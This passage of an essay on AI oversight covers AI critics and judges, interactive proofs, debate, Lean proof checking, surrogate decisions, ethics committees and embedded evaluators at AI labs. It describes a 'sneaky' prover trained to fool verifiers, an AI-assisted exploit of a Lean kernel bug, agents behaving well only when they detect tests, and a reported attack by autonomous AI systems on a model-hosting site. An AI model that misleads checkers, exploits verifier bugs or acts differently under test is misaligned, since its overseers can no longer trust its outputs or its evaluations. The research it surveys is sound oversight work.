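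In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models detect flaws in experimental designs. They took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and planted a flaw in each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. For each of 1,858 experiments, models saw both versions and had to choose the sounder design. The best, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose correctly in both presentation orders about 78–79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When models scored each design separately, as a reviewer normally would, the best one rated the original higher only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

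The results also show how often different companies' models miss the same items. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each had to be right in both orders, and on average they missed about 31% of the items. If their errors were independent, all three would have missed the same 53 or so of the 1,858 items, but they all missed 290. Some of those items were faulty, since human reviewers accepted only about two-thirds of the ones they checked from this group. But even two-thirds of 290 is more than three times the expected number. Some overlap is normal, as it is among human reviewers, but it makes a second or third opinion less likely to catch the first model's mistakes.

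Carro and colleagues found a similar limit with panels of AI judges, where panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels that mixed different companies' models, but it did not help panels made up of copies of one model. In the single-model panels, minority judges primed with a true belief gave up their right answer more often than those primed with a false belief gave up their wrong one. In the mixed panels, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Mixing models therefore seems to help, even though the three companies' models in *Tampered ML* shared many blind spots.

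Models in *Tampered ML* often noticed the planted flaw but excused it. They treated extra detail as a sign of rigour, or accepted a bad choice because it was common practice. Two models did better on difficult items when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw and asked them to find it. The programmer might also learn more by asking a second system what is wrong with a command than by asking whether the command is sound. But every pair in the test contained a flawed design, whereas most of her agent's commands are harmless, and a system asked what is wrong with a harmless command may invent a fault.

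### Whether the judge is still judging

An assistant can help the programmer understand why a command is dangerous, or it can give her a verdict to repeat. Claude Code's classifier blocks a command without her input, so it does neither. Critique and debate are supposed to leave the decision with the judge, but a rise in her accuracy doesn't show that they do, because she could also become more accurate by repeating correct verdicts.

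In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic. A company could have got nearly the same results by using the critic's verdict without a judge. The judge adds something only if she catches the critic's mistakes, so the useful measurement is how often she agrees with the critic when it is right and how often she agrees when it is wrong.

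We can make this calculation for the consultancies in the study by Rahman and colleagues, because the consultant argued for a false answer about half the time. Judges sided with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it argued for the right answer and 63% of those where it argued for a wrong one, so they could tell the difference only to some extent.

Suppose those judges behaved the same way with a consultant that was right 95% of the time. Their accuracy would be

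0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.37 ≈ 82%,

up from 60% in the study, although they would be no better at spotting bad advice. They would also do worse than if they had simply obeyed. The gap between 84% and 63% would stay the same, which makes it a better measure of their judgement than overall accuracy.

In a debate with assigned sides, the judge hears one adviser for each answer, so she cannot blindly defer. To score above 50%, she has to respond to some difference between the advisers. That difference could be one of style, so researchers would also need to test whether she can use what she learned without help. Carro and colleagues tried a version of this test, asking people about a related point that the debate had not covered. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

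The programmer's employer could run the same kind of test with a critic set up to endorse some harmful commands and object to some safe ones, and count how often she follows it. If she accepts nearly every harmful command that the critic endorses, the critic is making the decision. That may be acceptable if the critic is good enough, but the company should then test the critic as the decision-maker and stop counting her click as a second check.

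## Checking claims without understanding them

A company that lets a critic decide still needs a way to judge the critic. This is easy for some claims, because a person can test them without following the reasoning behind them. If an agent claims to have recovered the password to an old archive, the programmer can type it in and see whether the archive opens, even if she doesn't understand how the agent recovered it.

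Computer scientists study the limits of such tests through interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in the 1980s. Here, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, usually with some randomness, and checks the answers. The proof must be sound, meaning that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small probability, whatever the prover does. It must also be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability.

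Soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one that knows the procedure and is far more capable than the verifier. Debate experiments can't establish this, because they test only the arguments that particular models make.

### When the verifier is a person

The classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that never makes mistakes. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc replace it with a person who sometimes does. In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule that a language model claims has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, she lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. In each round she picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant records, and compares them with the originals.

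She rejects the claim at the first failed check. Each passed check adds evidence, and she accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects it.

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when she carries it out correctly, and c is the lowest chance that she does so. The result, q̄, is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes the check as she actually performs it. To keep the chance of false acceptance below δ, she accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

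The first theorem states that the probability of a false claim ever reaching the threshold is at most δ. Evidence for a false claim behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes everything on each round of a game that is fair at best. Her money does not grow on average, so the chance that £1 ever becomes £20 is at most one in twenty. The bound δ holds even if the model adapts its answers to every question asked so far.

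Let a be the lowest chance that an honest model answers a question adequately. The second theorem shows that the organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds, if her budget is large enough to reach the threshold. More rounds therefore make a false acceptance less likely but give a true claim more chances to fail.

Neither theorem assumes independent rounds, and only the second needs an honest model. But c has to hold after every possible conversation, including one where the model gives accurate answers in a layout that makes her misread them. An average error rate from a user study would not establish that. The theorems also take q, c and a as given. For the schedule, q follows from the list, because a random draw from J requirements finds a conflict with probability at least 1/J. Nobody has measured c for people doing this kind of review.

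The paper's simulations do not measure it either, because a second language model played the human's part. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers it accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the others. A pair of GPT models showed a similar gap, and a pair of Gemini models showed a much smaller one that could be due to chance.

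On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which introduced the set-up, attributes such failures to the verifier's lack of subject knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the same exam, accepting 73.5% of GPT-5.5's right first answers and 36.9% of its wrong ones. None of these verifiers ran prescribed random checks or used the evidence threshold, so the results do not test the theorems.

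### Counting the checks

Suppose the programmer's agent claims that every file on its deletion list has a working backup. She can pick a file at random, restore its backup and compare the two. Assume for now that if the claim is false, at least a tenth of the files have no good backup. Each check then misses the problem at most 90% of the time, so her chance of accepting a false claim after n checks is at most 0.9^n. It takes 29 checks to bring this bound below 5%, whether the list has a thousand files or a million.

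Suppose she overlooks one bad backup in five. Each check then catches the problem only 8% of the time, so she needs 36 checks. If she also wrongly fails 1% of good backups, a true claim has a 0.99^36, or about 70%, chance of passing all 36, so she would reject about three in ten honest proposals by mistake.

She can recover most of these by looking again before she rejects anything. If her mistakes on the two looks are independent, she wrongly rejects only one good backup in 10,000. But she also rejects only 64% of the bad ones instead of 80%, so she needs more checks.

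| The programmer's errors | Checks needed | Chance that a true claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 100% |
| Misses one bad backup in five | 36 | 100% |
| Also fails 1% of good backups | 36 | 70% |
| The same errors, with a second look at each failure | 46 | 99.5% |

Zhang and colleagues use a single figure, c, for both of her kinds of error, which makes a large difference. With c at 0.8, their formula also gives 36 checks, but it guarantees a true claim only a 0.8^36 chance of passing, about 0.03%, because every error she makes could be to fail a good backup. A company applying the theory should measure misses and false alarms separately.

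The assumption about a tenth of the files matters even more. Suppose the list has 1,000 files and only one, the payroll record, lacks a backup. Even with no human error, she needs 2,995 random draws to find it with 95% probability. If she never draws the same file twice, she needs 950, so she might as well check all 1,000.

The conference organiser has the same difficulty. If there are 100 requirements and she carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, she needs more than 300 passed random checks to bring the chance of missing a single conflict below 5%. Zhang and colleagues allow her only 20. If her errors are independent, checking the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss a single conflict only 1% of the time. Random sampling is useful when a false claim would be wrong in many places.

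### Spreading an error out

Some problems have a structure that lets a verifier use checks many of which will fail if there is even one small error. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that does this for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose a prover claims that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and one of the million numbers in C is wrong. A verifier who recalculates one entry of C at random will almost certainly miss the error.

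Freivalds' verifier instead tosses a coin for each column to make a list r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two always agree.

For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover's C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the verifier computes A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), so she catches the error. She also catches it with (1, 1), but not with (1, 0) or (0, 0), which leave out the column containing the error.

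Each test detects a wrong product of any size with probability at least one half, so twenty tests reduce the chance of missing the error to about one in a million. Each test on the large matrices takes a few million operations, while multiplying them the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications.

Zhang and colleagues use Freivalds' test to ask whether a person should do one long check or several short ones. With the effort and error rates they assume, multiplying the matrices directly gives a false-acceptance limit of 6.2%, above their 5% target, because a person may make a mistake in the long calculation. Five rounds of the test lower the limit to 3.3%, and a correct product still passes at least 91% of the time. The result depends on their assumptions, since direct multiplication also meets the target if they halve its assumed difficulty.

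The programmer could get some of the same benefit by running payroll on a copy of the server after the agent has deleted the files from it. One run tests every file that payroll reads during that run, so a single missing record can make it fail. However, Freivalds' test has a known chance of catching any wrong product, while nobody knows the chance that a trial run catches a bad deletion. For example, the run would miss the deletion of a file that payroll opens only at the end of the tax year.

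### Asking a person about one step

In their work on the theory of debate, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) treat a task as a long computation that sometimes needs a person's judgement. One model sets out the steps, and the other may dispute one of them. The verifier, an efficient algorithm, checks only the disputed step and consults a person only if that step needs human judgement. Suppose the agent's deletion plan rests on 4,000 small judgements about whether anyone still needs a file. If the opposing model disputes the judgement on file 2,317, a person has to consider only that file.

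This saves much human effort, but it depends on an honest debater who can find the faulty step. It also defines a correct answer by human judgement. If the programmer would have said that nobody needs file 2,317, deleting it counts as correct even if payroll breaks. The theorems protect against an AI system that departs from her judgement, but not against her own mistakes.

People are also not always good at judging steps in isolation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

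*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) objects that oversight is most important when nobody knows whether any model is honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi, in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), therefore designed proofs with a single prover that the verifier need not trust. One version requires the task to be robust, which roughly means that a few wrong judgements along the way would not change the result. A wrong result must then come from many wrong steps, so random checks can find one, just as they can find a missing backup when a tenth of the backups are missing. Chen, Kalai and Xi think adding redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, but they leave it to later work to determine which realistic tasks qualify.

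Their protocols need substantially more work from the verifier than debate does. Rewinding is a proposed way to reduce that work. With a model, unlike with a human witness, the verifier can return to an earlier point in the conversation and ask a different question, and the model has no memory of the first one.

### Training models to write checkable answers

These protocols take the prover's answers as given, but a developer can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model in turn. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate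 and the verifier became harder to fool.

People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, their accuracy rose on the helpful prover's solutions and fell on the sneaky prover's, so the same process made one model easier to check and the other better at misleading people. A developer would release only the helpful model, but its reviewers could still be misled if it behaved in some of the same ways as the sneaky one.

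A model trained to give checkable answers also solves fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid this loss by training one model only to find correct solutions and a second "translator" model to rewrite each solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Likewise, the programmer's agent could choose a command in whatever way works best, and a second model could present it to her. The second model's version would give her something to check, even if it did not describe how the first model chose the command.

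### Mathematics that nobody had read

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had to decide what to do with proofs that AI systems had written faster than people could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers of new results. Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had assumed. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. OpenAI's paper gives a faster algorithm. A machine-checked proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute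 the hypothesis.

Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The paper's page on Hexagon, a site for mathematical papers, is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that were easier to follow but gave weaker bounds. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version. Fortnow had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. OpenAI also arranged for three specialists, two of whom had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, to verify and study its proof.

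The machine-checked proof was written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. In the terms of interactive proofs, the kernel is a weak verifier that reads the whole proof. It doesn't need random sampling because a computer can practically check every step, and the check doesn't require understanding why the theorem is true.

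Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he does not know they are true until he has studied them. The authority is better than most because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, but the size required can be a problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to run Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The reviewer's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores.

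### What a proof checker leaves open

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a short definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean accepts the definition, though it would reject any attempted proof of the statement.

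A more dangerous mistake would make the formal statement easier to prove than the real one. The proof would then pass, and only someone who read the statement carefully would notice. About 290 of OpenAI's results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture.

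Reading the statement can itself be a large task. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement relies on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

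A written proof can also differ from its formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a wrong proof, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The written proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. A reader told only that the proof had passed could have gone on believing the wrong argument.

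Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. For example, one estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They argue that a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof cannot rely on Lean's verification of a different step. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the differences cast no doubt on the theorem, which Lean has verified.

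The kernel can have faults too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), describes a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar produced with AI help in July 2026. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because of a missing check. A week-old version of a second, independently written checker also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug. The error was in an expression that the kernel never inspected and the second checker let through. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report.

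Soundness is supposed to hold against every prover, but here an AI-assisted prover exploited a verifier that people had trusted for years. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), users can now run four additional checkers on a proof with one command. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. As with Goldman's expert witnesses, several checkers are better than one only if they have different faults. A third checker had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

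### Asking authors to understand their own results

Correct proofs that nobody understands are a practical problem for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. These people probably could not explain the result or answer questions about it. STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous conferences, and its site lists 1,665 papers for 2027.

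For 2027, each STOC submission needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch it, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Each author may submit at most five papers, and the organisers post all the papers publicly under the authors' names.

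These rules test the author's understanding, which a proof checker cannot do. The test is imperfect, because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. Checking every step does not guarantee understanding either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he spent many hours checking all of a difficult proof, but had no intuition for it when his adviser asked.

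A conference needs people who understand a result because those people will teach it, simplify it and build on it. The programmer needs to understand a command only when a reliable check leaves out something that matters.

### Which claims have such checks

Zhang and colleagues limit their method to claims with a definite truth value and checks that a person can carry out. Several of the agent's claims qualify. Software can confirm that a command touches nothing outside one folder, and a person can restore a sample of backups. But before the method can apply to "this deletion is safe", someone has to replace that claim with a list of conditions, and the check will miss any danger the list leaves out. The same gap exists between a Lean statement and what a mathematician meant by it.

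Closing the gap can be hard even for simple ideas. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow considers the claim that a computer can combine a few simple operations in a reasonable amount of time, a step so obvious that he had left it out of an earlier explanation. Stating and proving it in Lean turns out to be very complicated. AI systems are quickly getting better at such work, and OpenAI posted a formal proof of one of his hard examples before he published the post. But even a more capable model cannot find the right formal version of "harmless to customers" unless people settle what they mean by it, because that phrase, unlike "reasonable amount of time", has no agreed mathematical definition.

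Chen, Kalai and Xi's verifier is too weak to perform the computation but has a full description of it. They list as a related open problem the case where people want an AI system to do something they cannot do or describe, such as design a safe successor to itself. There may then be no description to check the answer against.

Claims about an agent's character are even harder to check. To show that an agent will never act against its user, a verifier would need to know what the agent does in every situation. She could test a random sample, but an agent that misbehaves in one situation in a million would almost certainly pass.

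Freivalds' test solves a similar problem by spreading the error out, and it also depends on timing. The prover must hand over C before the verifier makes her random choices, so it cannot adjust the answer to suit the test. An agent's future behaviour is not fixed before the test. If the agent can tell a test from ordinary work, it can behave well in every test, and choosing tests at random no longer protects the verifier. Anthropic translated Claude's activations and found that some models privately conclude that they are being tested.

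A verifier can check even less when the question is one of value. Suppose the old files include ten years of customer complaints, and the company has to decide whether they might be useful enough in a future investigation to justify the storage cost and the privacy risk. An agent could prove how much space the files take up and who has opened them, but no proof could establish how much weight the company should give to customers' privacy, and the customers may disagree with the programmer about that.

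## Handing the decision to a more competent body

The programmer can pass the question of whether ten years of customer complaints are worth keeping to people who know more or have a better claim to answer it, such as the company's lawyers. Doctors also turn to others when a patient is unconscious, has advanced dementia or is too young to decide.

### Deciding for a patient who cannot

When an adult patient cannot decide, a surrogate decides for them, usually a relative or someone the patient named in advance. The surrogate tries either to make the choice the patient would have made, which is the substituted-judgement standard, or to choose what is best for the patient, which is the best-interests standard. In the United States, surrogates generally use best interests only when nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses best interests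 throughout, but the decision-maker must consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, so the two standards overlap.

Substituted judgement is strange when the patient never had relevant wishes. Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had leukaemia and a mental age of under three. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the highest court in Massachusetts asked what he would choose if he were competent and took his actual incompetence into account. It approved withholding chemotherapy, partly because he could not have understood why people were making him suffer. The court called this his choice, though it had no earlier choice of his to rely on.

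Courts can also require strong evidence before a surrogate does something irreversible. Nancy Cruzan's parents wanted to end her tube feeding after a car crash left her permanently unconscious. In 1990 the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. It reasoned that a mistaken decision to stop, unlike one to continue, could not be corrected later. The programmer's company could use the same rule for deletions.

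Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients want. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses and surrogates tried to guess their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

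Even the 68% figure may overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always predicts refusal is right 70% of the time. Shalowitz and Wendler later found that a rule based on what most people want in the same situation predicted patients' choices about as well as relatives did. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the patients'. In a randomised trial the same year with 401 older patients and their chosen surrogates, Peter Ditto and colleagues found that neither writing down instructions nor discussing them made the surrogates more accurate.

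In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how strictly others should follow their instructions. 39% wanted no departures, but 31% would have given their surrogate and doctor complete freedom to override them. For the second group, the surrogate's authority came from the patient's trust and did not depend on accurate predictions. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train a language model on a patient's own writing to predict the patient's choices. Such a model might well predict more accurately than a daughter, who would be right 68% of the time, but relying on it would go against the wishes of a patient who wanted his daughter to decide.

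### Committees that screen a study first

A research ethics committee reviews a study before anyone is asked to consent to it. The United States began to require such committees in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors had left black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, with untreated syphilis for decades. An American committee has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. It may approve a study only if the researchers have minimised the risks and the remaining risks are reasonable for the expected benefits. The committee limits what researchers may ask of volunteers, who still decide for themselves whether to take part.

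Committees often disagree with one another. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) sent one low-risk study of medical records and surveys to the committees for 43 American veterans' clinics. One exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky, so at least some of the committees were wrong.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a harder test in 2009. It invented a company and a surgical gel, wrote a dangerous study in which surgeons would pour the gel into patients' abdomens, and sent it to three commercial committees. All three had a reason to be lenient, because researchers pay commercial committees for their reviews. Two still rejected the study, and the third approved it unanimously. Three committees are far too few to estimate an error rate.

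Nobody has a good estimate of that rate. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American committees in 2011 and found wide differences in how they worked but little evidence on whether they protect participants. In 2023 the GAO was still recommending that the government find ways to measure this. Sreenivasan's argument that a volunteer can safely be ignorant relies on a committee whose reliability is unknown. (It may be high. Committees could be preventing a great deal of harm by discouraging researchers from proposing bad studies, and none of these tests would detect that.)

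### Regulators and fiduciaries

Every EU country has a data protection authority that can inspect a company's premises, demand information and order the company to stop using data. It can see material that may be withheld from the person affected, as in CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet. The authority must also be independent. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany for letting regional governments supervise the authorities that policed private companies, because even the risk of political influence could affect their decisions.

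An independent authority can still do too little. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish authority that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could reach it. The authority declined to investigate. Schrems went to court, and in 2015 the Court of Justice held that authorities must examine such complaints and struck down the agreement under which Facebook sent the data. He could challenge the authority because a court could overrule it and because he understood the issue better than most of the people the authority was supposed to protect.

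The American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) putting the duty on the company itself. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, must act in the interests of a client who depends on them. Because the client knows less and cannot easily check the work, the law imposes duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argued that online companies have a similar relationship with their users and should owe them similar, if lighter, duties.

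Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the comparison with doctors fails because of how these companies make money. A company that relies on targeted advertising earns more when users spend more time on its site and reveal more about themselves, and its directors already owe duties to its shareholders. Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a duty to users would come first. That deals with the legal conflict, but a company would still profit from every breach that nobody noticed.

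By inference, such a duty would forbid the developer of the programmer's agent from training it to win approvals that the programmer would regret. Someone would still have to check whether the developer had complied.

### A panel that consents for everyone

Data often concerns people who never had a chance to agree, such as passers-by recorded by a home security camera. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose letting a randomly chosen panel of citizens, called a consent assembly, decide for the group. The proposal is modelled on citizens' assemblies, which Ireland used for abortion and same-sex marriage.

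A regulator or company would submit a request explaining what it wants to do with the data, why, and what the effects might be. The organisers, perhaps the data protection authority, would invite a large random sample of people and choose members by lot from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the assembly resembles the population in traits such as age and income, and perhaps in attitudes to privacy. Members would hear from industry, regulators, lawyers and campaigners, and discuss the request with a neutral facilitator. They could refuse it or set conditions. To keep the number of assemblies manageable, each would consider a purpose, such as measuring advertisements, and could give different answers for different kinds of company.

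Having citizens' assemblies decide would take far less of people's time than asking everyone to decide individually. The larger assemblies have about 100 members who meet for about 20 days, which is some 16,000 hours at eight hours a day. A thousand assemblies of that size would take 16 million hours, about 0.03% of the 54 billion hours that McDonald and Cranor estimated Americans would need to read their privacy policies. Members would also have time to learn and could question the company, which people can't do when they are shown a cookie banner.

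Kyi and colleagues have not tested their proposal and leave trials to later research. Their evidence comes from similar exercises. In one analysis of citizens' assemblies, three-quarters of the proposed policies had the support of more than 90% of members. In another study, people negotiating privacy settings with one another reached agreement in 97.5% of scenarios, in just over three minutes on average. These results are encouraging, but agreement doesn't show that members were well informed, because they would also agree if they had all heard the same misleading presentation.

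A harder problem is that the panel's vote would also apply to people who would have refused. On Manson and O'Neill's account, consent waives a rule that protects the person who gives it, and it is hard to see how a hundred strangers could waive that rule for someone else. An assembly's decision looks more like a law, which can bind people who voted against it. Kyi and colleagues suggest that groups with particular concerns, such as marginalised communities, might decide separately, because a general panel could override them. A purely random panel of 100 also has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Organisers can prevent this by adjusting the draw, but only for groups they have thought of. A person who disagrees with her own group would still need an individual right to opt out.

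### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside reviewers of AI companies now have more access than before. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that month. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that his promise came after details were disclosed about an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

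Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, as the first evaluators. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes.

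OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed topic and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment,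 but it cannot publish results about unreleased models. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods used to control them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the deal. NPR reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen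 the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

| Reviewing body | Source of its power | What it can see | Can it stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American research ethics committee | Law | The study plan, before the study starts | Yes |
| EU data protection authority | Law | Premises, records and personal data | Yes |
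| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Internal tools and information | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreement with the company | Selected models, tests and transcripts | No |

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR had already done a narrower review of Anthropic. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

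Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk, as of July, was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

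A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would probably report low risk even when the risk is high. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and the method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also reports "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, the finding raises her confidence only to 83%. If it did so only 10% of the time, her confidence would rise to 97%. These rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, which is much of what troubled METR.

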